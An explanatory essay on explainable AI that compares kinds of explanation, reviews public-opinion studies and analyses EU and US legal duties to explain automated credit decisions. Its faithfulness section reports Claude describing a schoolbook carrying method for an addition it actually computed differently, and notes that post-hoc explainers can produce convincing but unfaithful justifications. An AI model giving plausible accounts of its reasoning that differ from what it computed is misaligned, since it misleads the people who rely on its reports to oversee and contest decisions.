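# What the public means by explainable AI, and whether interpretability research can deliver it

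## What counts as an explanation of an AI decision

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The term is about half a century old, according to Liao and Varshney's *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), and first applied to expert systems, which were programs that followed rules supplied by human specialists. It came back into wide use after 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA called for research on AI systems that people could understand and trust. By then machine learning had changed the problem, because a machine learning model derives its own rules from data, and a large one contains too many numerical settings for anyone to read through. Lenders now use such models to score loan applications, and public bodies use them to help decide who receives benefits.

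The affected person is the one whose loan, job or benefit is at stake. The decision-maker is the organisation that uses the AI system to decide and owes the explanation. The model usually produces only a number. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit system in which a model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose probability exceeds a threshold. A refusal therefore depends on both the model's estimate and a threshold that people chose, and explaining how the model calculated the estimate does not explain why they chose that threshold.

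It is less clear what the affected person can expect to hear. Tajouri and colleagues point out that neither of the main European laws on the subject defines "explanation", and researchers use the word for at least five different things.

### Five senses of the word

| What the explanation gives | Question it answers | What a refused loan applicant might read |
|---|---|---|
| The factors that counted | Why did I get this result? | "Your income is too low for the amount you requested." |
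| What would have changed the result | What would have had to be different? | "With $5,000 more in income, you would have got the loan." |
| The internal computation | What happened inside the model? | A trace of the steps between the application data and the score |
| A justification | Why was this the right decision under the rules? | "Our credit policy protects borrowers from debts they cannot carry." |
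| A general description of the system | How does the system work overall? | "We score income, debts and payment history against the records of past borrowers." |

An account of the factors that counted identifies the items in the application that affected the result, and in which direction. Many methods give each item a number. Tajouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical applicant whose risk score starts from a base value of 0.4. A low income adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, and the total of 0.8 leads to a refusal. Researchers call this a feature attribution, where "feature" means an input factor. The adverse action notice that US law requires when a lender refuses credit is also an account of this kind. It must state the principal reasons for the refusal, but it need not contain any numbers.

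A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that it serves a different goal from a list of the main factors. The list tells applicants what the lender held against them, whereas a counterfactual tells them how to get a different answer next time and so tends to pick out factors on which they narrowly fell short. An applicant whose worst problem can't be fixed this year might still gain approval by changing something minor, and if they receive only the counterfactual, they might never learn about the worst problem. Among people who want counterfactual explanations, Liao and Varshney distinguish those who ask "why not?" because a result surprised them from those who want recourse, meaning steps they can take to get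 a different decision.

Anyone who can send altered applications to a model and record the scores can produce both of these without examining its internal workings. An account of the internal computation describes which intermediate quantities the model works out and how they combine into the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek such accounts for neural networks, the type of model behind today's language systems.

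A justification gives reasons to think a decision was right. It need not describe how anyone reached the decision, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, includes this point in its definition. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the difference between explanation and justification with a refused loan. The lender explains that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the monthly instalments. Even if this is true, the applicant may still ask who chose that level and why. The justification is that the lender's policy exists to keep people out of debts they cannot afford, and that the income level comes from statistical models and regulatory guidelines. A justification may even appeal to a norm that nobody had in mind when building the system, provided that the result complies with it.

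That freedom makes a justification easy to abuse. In another of their examples, an employer's system rejects every candidate who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood, and the employer tells them that it hires locally to support the community. This reason is respectable but may hide a wish to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also warns that a rational-sounding justification can discourage people from contesting a decision that has no good defence.

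Several authors nonetheless think explainable AI has neglected this sense. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that people affected by a decision ask why it is right as well as how the system produced it, and that no amount of technical detail will answer the first question. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that understanding why a decision is correct does more than access to the algorithm's inner workings to serve fairness and contestability (the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reviewed and corrected).

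A general description covers the system as a whole. Liao and other researchers interviewed 20 designers and collected more than 50 questions that users ask about AI products. Many were about the system in general, such as what data the developers trained it on, how often it is right, and what its output is for. A general description can be accurate without explaining an individual decision. For example, past defaults might be the most important factor in a credit model on average across all applicants, but that doesn't tell an applicant who has never defaulted why they were refused.

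*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) divides explanations differently. It includes a category for institutional explanations, which tell people who approved a decision and who supervises that person. It adds that giving one type of explanation does not fulfil the duty to give another. For example, listing the factors used in a decision does not show that it was right to use them.

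### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation in any of the descriptive senses can be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often conflated. A faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model produced its output. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful.

A plausible explanation can be unfaithful to what the model computed, as an example in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows. The company's language model, Claude, correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1. The researchers traced the computation inside the network and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, the other worked out its exact last digit,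 and the two results combined to give 95. This account is much more faithful than Claude's, though the researchers caution that their tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes. A reader who learned to carry the 1 may well find Claude's explanation more convincing.

Some techniques make this split likely. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a justification for the model's output. It learns to produce text that resembles a human explanation, but nothing in its training ties that text to what the model did. They ask readers to imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with such an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason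 to doubt it.

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. People may also make better decisions with an explanation even if it is unfaithful. Suppose a system highlights words in a text to show what its answer rests on, but it highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights bear no relation to how the system reached any of its answers.

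Plausible explanations have legitimate uses. A nurse who receives a recommendation to change a dose may get little from a list showing that age contributed +0.12 and blood pressure −0.08. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose systems that instead explain to practitioners why a recommendation makes sense in context and, where appropriate, put plausibility in that context ahead of algorithmic detail. They acknowledge that keeping such explanations faithful is an open governance problem. The danger is that a reader will mistake an explanation built to make sense for a record of what the model did.

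Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that critics will always find some input on which a given method fails. They suggest asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact standard, under which a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to produce the decision, but may omit the rest of the computation. It is harder to measure whether an explanation meets such a standard. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

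### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A decision-maker that wants faithful explanations has two broad options. It can use a model built to be readable, such as a short list of if-then rules or a formula that adds up a few weighted factors, and the model is then its own explanation. Or it can use a model that nobody can read, commonly called a black box, and apply a separate method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation. This is often a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs.

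Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation. She argues that if a simple second model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so the second model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the affected person cannot know which. An explanation can also be false when the two models' outputs agree. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history and never use race. Since both factors correlate with race in US data, an imitation could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based on race alone. The explanation given to a defendant would then be that the model predicted a new arrest because they are Black, even though the model never used race.

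Jacovi and Goldberg, however, point out that the claim that a system is "readable" also needs testing. Researchers had long treated attention, a mechanism in language models that gives some words more weight than others, as a built-in explanation. Later studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. Liao and Varshney add that an approximation can be good enough for some purposes, such as roughly predicting what the system will do.

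People usually defend black boxes as more accurate than readable models. Rudin calls this supposed trade-off a myth, at least for data that come as tables of meaningful factors, as loan applications do. More recent results suggest that readable models are less accurate, but often only slightly. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best black box scored 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, and a readable model that adds up one curve per factor scored 0.900. *XNNTab* (2025) compares a neural network designed to be readable with three black boxes on seven benchmarks, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The readable network came within about 0.02 of the best black box on five benchmarks and was marginally ahead of all three on one. On another, it scored 0.878 against 0.942. A lender cannot know in advance how much accuracy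 a readable model would lose, but it can build both kinds and compare them.

### A refused loan

We can compare the different kinds of explanation using one invented case. A person applies for a loan, and four things in the application count against them: a short credit history, high card utilisation (they are using most of the limit on their credit cards), a past delinquency (a seriously late payment) and several recent credit inquiries (checks that lenders make when someone asks for credit). The lender's model adds up a risk score as follows.

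| Factor | Added to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Short credit history and high card utilisation, both present | 4 |
| Either of those two without the other | 0 |
| Past delinquency | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 |
| **This applicant's total** | **9.5** |

The lender refuses anyone who scores above 6, so it refuses this applicant.

The factors and their values come from Shanklin and colleagues, who use them to examine how lenders select the reasons they give. Their example has no cut-off, so the threshold of 6 is added here. Their values are in log-odds, a scale on which statisticians can add up effects on a probability, but here they work as plain points, counted from zero for an applicant with none of the four problems. The sizes are not realistic, since 4 points on the log-odds scale multiply the odds of default by about 55.

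The score is 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I, where H is the short history, U the utilisation, D the delinquency and I the inquiries. Each letter is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. The case is awkward because the 4 points come from H and U jointly, and neither factor adds any points alone. The whole model fits on one line, so a reader, unlike an applicant facing a real lender's black box, can check any explanation of this refusal against it.

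## What people say they want explained, and what they would give up for it

Researchers have asked the public about explanations in surveys, experiments, workshops, interviews and citizens' juries. Most respondents had to imagine an AI decision, and many did not know where organisations already use AI to make decisions. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the Alan Turing Institute, reports a representative UK survey of 3,513 people in late 2024. Only 24% had heard of AI being used to assess how likely someone is to repay a loan, and 18% had heard of it being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

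The answers also depend on what people must give up for an explanation. Most people value one when they give up nothing, but they disagree about whether to accept a less accurate system to get it.

### Explanations at no cost

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) report seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined an explainable AI as one whose decisions "can be explained in non-technical terms", so that people can understand how it reaches them. In the first study, 170 people rated how important it was for AI to be explainable in each of 20 uses, "even if it performs accurately", on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision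 and AI that only recommended one to a human.

The result held when the researchers replaced "explainable" with "understandable" and surveyed representative samples in both countries. The average rating was 3.70 in the US and 3.68 in the UK, and high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points above low-stakes ones. Uses such as parole hearings and photo albums differ in more than their stakes, so the researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource within a single decision, such as who gets a vaccine. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The researchers mention loans among the scarce resources that AI helps to allocate, so a loan refusal is the kind of decision for which people say explanations matter most.

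These ratings don't show how strongly people want explanations, because someone can call them extremely important for every system on the list without giving anything up.

### Explanations at the price of accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues asked people to set a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The researchers told participants that an ideal system would be both, but that in practice more accurate systems are often less explainable. (Rudin disputes this trade-off for data such as loan applications.) A representative sample of 1,344 Americans set the slider for five decisions, about vaccines, first responders in a hurricane, insurance claims, hiring and seats for standby passengers. On average they leaned towards accuracy, by 0.32 from a midpoint of zero. An earlier group of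 112 people had leaned the same way by 0.36. Based on the published statistics, the lean was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, a common measure of how widely answers vary, so a large minority of answers probably favoured explainability.

Participants favoured accuracy even more when stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions under which people had rated explanations most important. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the overall preference for accuracy. The researchers describe the effects of stakes and scarcity in the large sample as extremely small, and when they ran a further experiment without mentioning that either could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

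The wording probably accounts for part of the preference for accuracy. People might well want a perfectly accurate system that nobody can explain, but even someone who cares a great deal about explanations has reason to avoid the other end of the slider, because a system that is not at all accurate is useless however clearly it is explained. The researchers add that defining accuracy in terms of "mistakes" may have made it more attractive. They also left out the result of each decision, so participants didn't have to imagine having just been turned down. In another of their studies, 261 people considered four systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. On average they rated explanations above 3.7 for every system, though again they didn't have to give anything up.

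The Ada Lovelace Institute got the opposite result with a different question. It told respondents that many AI systems aim to decide "faster and more accurately than is possible for a human", but that nobody may be able to explain how a system reached its decision. When shown several statements, only 8% of respondents thought accuracy was more important than an explanation, whereas 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision. However, the 62% appears to include the 37% who thought humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. These people rejected automated decisions altogether, which leaves about 25% who wanted AI systems that always give an explanation. Among people aged 18 to 34, the most popular answer was that systems should sometimes give an explanation even if it reduces accuracy.

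Neither question described a realistic trade-off. The slider ran between two extremes, and the survey did not specify how much accuracy people would lose in exchange for an explanation.

Two citizens' juries in England considered how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. A citizens' jury brings together a cross-section of the public for several days to hear expert witnesses, discuss a question and vote. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned these two with a health research centre in Manchester to inform its guidance on explaining AI decisions. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days in February 2019, one in Manchester and the other in Coventry. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), the jurors chose between three imaginary systems. One was right 75% of the time and gave a full explanation,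 one was right 85% of the time and gave a partial explanation, and one was right 95% of the time and gave none. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the combined votes.

| What the system decides | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has had a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
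| Who receives a donated kidney | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Which job applicants to shortlist | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Which offenders go to rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought patients most needed a correct result. They noted that doctors don't currently explain a stroke diagnosis, and some saw little use in an explanation because patients could not change the factors behind the result. In hiring, accuracy seemed less important to jurors because there may be no single best person for a job, and a rejected candidate could use the reasons to do better next time. In the criminal justice case, they wanted offenders to know what to work on and officers to be able to discuss the decision with them. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice than in the medical cases. The hiring vote was the least settled of the four, since Manchester's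 jurors split evenly among the three systems while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one.

Jurors also judged AI by what people normally do. Only one thought an AI decision needed an explanation where a human would not usually give one, and nobody wanted explanations in every context. This differs greatly from the 62% in the later survey, but the jurors considered particular cases over five days, while survey respondents answered one general question. A loan refusal is more like the hiring case than the medical ones. It is seldom an emergency, US lenders already have to give reasons, and applicants can change some of the factors. The applicant in the invented case, for example, could pay down their credit cards, although the past delinquency would remain on their record.

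The ICO acknowledges several problems with how it framed the choice. Some experts consider it a false choice, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. The materials may have overemphasised accuracy, and they left out how robust the systems were. The questions may also have led jurors to overlook the minority of people who receive an incorrect decision. In discussions the ICO held afterwards, some people from industry doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

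Workshops held later in 2019 give this doubt some support. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes how 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US discussed similar choices for three hours. Most of the research team worked for Google or the market research firm Ipsos. Some participants objected to a 95% accurate system because they pictured themselves among the 5% it gets wrong. One German compared it to poker, where even the best hand can lose. The researchers did not publish vote counts because the voting procedure varied between countries, so it's unclear how common this reaction was.

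Part of the difference between medicine and the other fields may also come from who gave evidence. As van der Veer and colleagues point out, jurors in the medical cases heard from people close to the decision's effects, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the system rather than be subject to it. In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) cites jurors' ambivalence to argue that the findings might have been different with other measures and forms of explanation.

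Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision might not match what the public wants. The jurors' votes in the stroke and kidney cases support that conclusion. But 27 of the 36 jurors in the hiring case, and 28 in the criminal justice case, chose a system with at least a partial explanation, and they gave up 10 or 20 percentage points of accuracy to get it.

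### What people would do with an explanation

Jurors and workshop participants mostly wanted explanations as a means to something else. Jurors who favoured them in the hiring and justice cases talked about challenging a decision, changing their behaviour and checking for bias. Participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops gave similar reasons. They wanted to spot errors, such as wrong data behind a poor score in the credit-scoring scenario. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Another thought it would be frustrating to have a low credit score if nobody could say how to improve it. Some saw an explanation as a sign of respect, and a few liked to know how things work. Others saw no need for one when the facts were plain, as with a fine for running a red light, or when they didn't expect to understand it.

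The form of explanation people prefer seems to depend on whether the decision went in the applicant's favour. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), which covers online advertising and loan applications, found that counterfactual explanations were unpopular, although academics favour them. In the loan experiment, people preferred a ranking of the factors to a counterfactual after an approval, but had no significant preference among the three formats on offer after a refusal.

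Some evidence also suggests that people want fuller explanations after bad news. A semi-factual explanation is a statement that the decision would have been the same even if a certain factor had been different. In a user study in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read 32 loan decisions and compared a bare semi-factual with a longer one that also named a further factor supporting it. They found the longer version more useful in 69% of choices about approved loans and 80% of choices about refused ones. However, they were judging other people's loans and could not ask for anything else.

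When people can ask anything, their questions range more widely. For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people in Austria who knew little about AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Half considered an algorithm that the Austrian employment agency had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The others considered a wristband that monitors older people and raises an alarm if they fall. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to question the researcher before voting on whether to adopt the system.

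Many of the participants' questions were about the people and institutions behind the system. They asked why anyone wanted to introduce it, who was responsible for it, what its consequences would be, how someone could misuse it and whether using it was right. None of these questions was in the earlier list that Liao and other researchers compiled from interviews with designers. Participants also asked what data the system used, which factors it considered and what mistakes it was likely to make. Participants who thought a system was risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

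The study's set-up may have encouraged both kinds of question. People about to vote on a system have reason to ask what it is for, and the shortened version of the designers' list that researchers handed out halfway through may have prompted some of the technical questions. Someone whose application had been refused might ask about the refusal first. Still, explaining which factors counted in a decision would not answer many of these participants' questions, because they were asking for a justification or for a general description of the system and its owners.

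### Appeals, negotiation and human judgement

The Ada Lovelace Institute also asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them choose several answers. Laws and regulations came first with 72%, up from 62% two years earlier, followed by procedures for appealing AI decisions (65%) and information on how AI systems had made decisions about them (61%). Since respondents could choose both, the four-point gap between appeals and information does not mean that people would give up information to get an appeal. But one of Woodruff's American participants, who expected not to understand some explanations anyway, would take the most accurate system without an explanation, provided that they could appeal and discuss the result with someone.

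Woodruff and colleagues also report that participants wanted "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. Participants thought AI was good at applying rigid criteria and bad at weighing anything hard to put into data. One Finnish participant doubted that an AI could tell whether an applicant would suit a particular team. A German participant pointed out that a rejected applicant can now try three institutions that apply different criteria, but if they all used the same system, a hundred applications would get the same answer.

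Evidence about lending supports this. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 59% of people worried that AI for assessing loan repayment would fail to account for differences between individuals, compared with 54% who worried about transparency. Xu and Qi's *Do Customers Exhibit Algorithm Aversion in Bank Loan Approvals?* found that bank customers generally preferred decisions by human loan officers, whom they saw as more humane and trustworthy. Customers accepted an algorithm more readily when they found its process easier to understand, so explanations may reduce this aversion. But an explanation cannot make a decision negotiable. The applicant in the invented case could learn that the past delinquency added 3 points to their score without anyone having to consider that they had missed the payment while in hospital.

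### Whether people look at explanations

People's stated views on explanations may differ from what they do when one is available. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI* with participants who acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. The 2,512 participants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*) reviewed pairs of unemployed borrowers. In each pair, the AI gave one borrower a less than 10% chance of default and the other a chance above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or overrule it and approve both. Some received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*.

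The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and to avoid the explanation. In one condition, which drew attention to checking for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

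Chan's further tests suggest that these participants were avoiding explanations that could reveal the AI had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female. People who learned this were more likely to overrule the AI's profitable recommendation. When Chan replaced race and gender with an irrelevant detail, the difference between the two bonus groups almost vanished. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan's plan for the experiment, describes this detail as whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial.

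These participants were in the decision-maker's position. Their choices suggest that a lender's staff may have a financial reason not to look at the information an applicant would want, but are not evidence that refused applicants would avoid explanations.

In a second experiment, Chan found another reason why people might not seek explanations. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, and said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused the label. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years studying for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably too pessimistic. Yet participants now offered 25.6% less for the explanation. Their offers rose only when Chan took them through this reasoning,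 and then by 23.7%. Refused applicants also have information about their own lives that the model lacks, and they may make the same mistake, so low demand for an explanation is not good evidence that it would be useless to them.

### What "explainable" meant in these studies

Nussberger and colleagues gave participants a definition of explainability that could cover either the factors behind a decision or a simplified account of the computation. The reminder beside the slider was narrower. In the scenario about standby passengers, participants read that explainability depended on understanding the criteria used to decide who needed to board urgently. They could reasonably have taken this to mean a list of rules or factors.

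The juries came closest to asking about a model's internal workings. A full explanation let someone always trace the system's reasoning from start to end, while a partial one showed which variables mattered but not how. In the invented loan case, a partial explanation would name the applicant's four problems, but only a full one would show that the short credit history and high card utilisation added points because both were present. However, the fully explainable system was an expert system, so tracing its reasoning meant following rules, which is much easier than working out what happens inside a neural network. No one asked jurors what an explanation should contain or what form it should take.

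Schmude's participants asked what kind of algorithm a system used, how it learned and what its overall logic was. A general description could answer all of these questions. Some of Chan's participants could see a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk, and others could see a feature attribution as well, but participants could choose only whether to see an explanation, not which kind. None of these studies had people choose between the factors behind a decision and an account of the model's internal computation, so they don't show how much the public wants an account of the computation.

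Most of the uses people described, however, depend on the explanation being faithful. An applicant who works on the wrong factor may be refused again, and one who appeals against a reason that played no part in the decision will probably waste the appeal. Data scientists at the ICO's discussions said that for people to challenge decisions or learn from them, explanations must justify the decision truthfully and not misrepresent the reasons to appease someone.

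## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Neither European nor American law gives everyone a general right to have an AI decision explained. Some duties to explain apply to certain types of decision, such as a refusal of credit, and others to decisions made in a certain way, such as entirely by computer. The duties also differ on whether the explanation must accurately describe the model. US credit rules and the EU's highest court both require this, while several newer laws require only a clear or meaningful explanation.

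### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When relying on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

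Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. The nearest binding provision is Article 15(1)(h), which lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decisions Article 22 covers, and about their significance and likely consequences.

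Researchers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the GDPR would create one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it did not, because the word "explanation" appeared only in a recital, and "the logic involved" could mean a general account of the system that an organisation could write before making any decision. Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. Under Wachter and colleagues' reading, the lender in the invented case could send every applicant the same paragraph about how it scores credit histories, while Selbst and Powles's reading would require it to tell this applicant something about how they came to score 9.5.

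It was also unclear who had to provide the explanation. A lender that buys scores from a credit agency may not know how the agency calculates them, while the agency can say that it only supplied a number and did not make the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case, involving SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender's choice depends heavily on it. The agency therefore owes the affected person the information directly.

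### The refused phone contract

The older dispute ended on 27 February 2025 with the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her finances automatically and found them too weak. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

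The agency had given CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at the score. That decision became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to act because it thought the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again.

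The Administrative Court in Vienna then found clear signs that the agency's information was false. The score it had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained the refusal.

The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this much. The Viennese court worried that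 organisations could give people incorrect information if people had no way to verify it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and the result it produced. Its reasoning, which resembles Selbst and Powles's, was that people cannot properly contest a decision, or give their view of it, without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the test as whether the person can understand which of their data the organisation used and how.

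The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible explanation is not enough. Applying this to CK's case, the Court said that if the agency had withheld the profile it gave the operator, CK could obtain it through her right of access. The agency would also have to explain how it arrived at that damaging profile and why it differed from the equally weighted result it had shown her.

The Court held that an organisation does not meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining, so a lender cannot refuse because nobody understands its neural network. Since the objection is to formulas that people cannot follow, a lender whose model is as short as the one in the invented case might well comply by sending its points table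 with a few words of guidance.

For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Viennese court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. The lender in the invented case could truthfully write that the applicant would have got the loan with lower card utilisation, since the total would have fallen from 9.5 to 5.5, below the threshold of 6. But that sentence omits the past delinquency and the recent inquiries, which make up the remaining 5.5 points. The Court did not specify how many such changes an organisation must describe, and describing only one reveals very little about the principles the organisation applied.

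The Court also did not give CK the means to check the explanation. It did not adopt the expert's list, and it pointed out that her right to verify her own data comes from a different part of Article 15. Affected people in the EU are therefore entitled to a faithful explanation, but they may be unable to check whether the one they receive is faithful.

When an organisation believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. An authority or court that sees the real formula could also notice that the explanation doesn't match it. But this procedure exists to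 settle disputes about secrecy, and the judgment creates no routine check on explanations.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including to Article 22. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament in mid-August 2026, so no change to Article 22 had been adopted.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

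The GDPR's duty to explain covers only decisions that are fully automated or that depend heavily on an automated score. If a loan officer considers the score along with the rest of the file before deciding, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, covers more of these cases. The European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry.

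The duty falls on the deployer, which is the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a system the Act lists as high-risk. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help authorities decide who receives benefits, but not systems that detect financial fraud. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that Article 86 covers any use that could, by its nature, materially influence the outcome. Recital 171 refers more narrowly to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

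A developer can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Developers assess this themselves, as Kowalski explains. Wendehorst and Dorffner think deployers should not have a similar exemption. On their view, if a system counts as high-risk, a bank using it could not avoid explaining a refusal by saying that the system's score played only a minor role in the decision.

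Article 86 entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The second phrase is about the decision, so it could include matters outside the model, such as the threshold or the loan officer's own reasons. It does not require an account of the model's internal computation. The article also has no equivalent of "actually applied". A court could reasonably hold that a false account is not an explanation of the decision, but the applicant would have to argue this.

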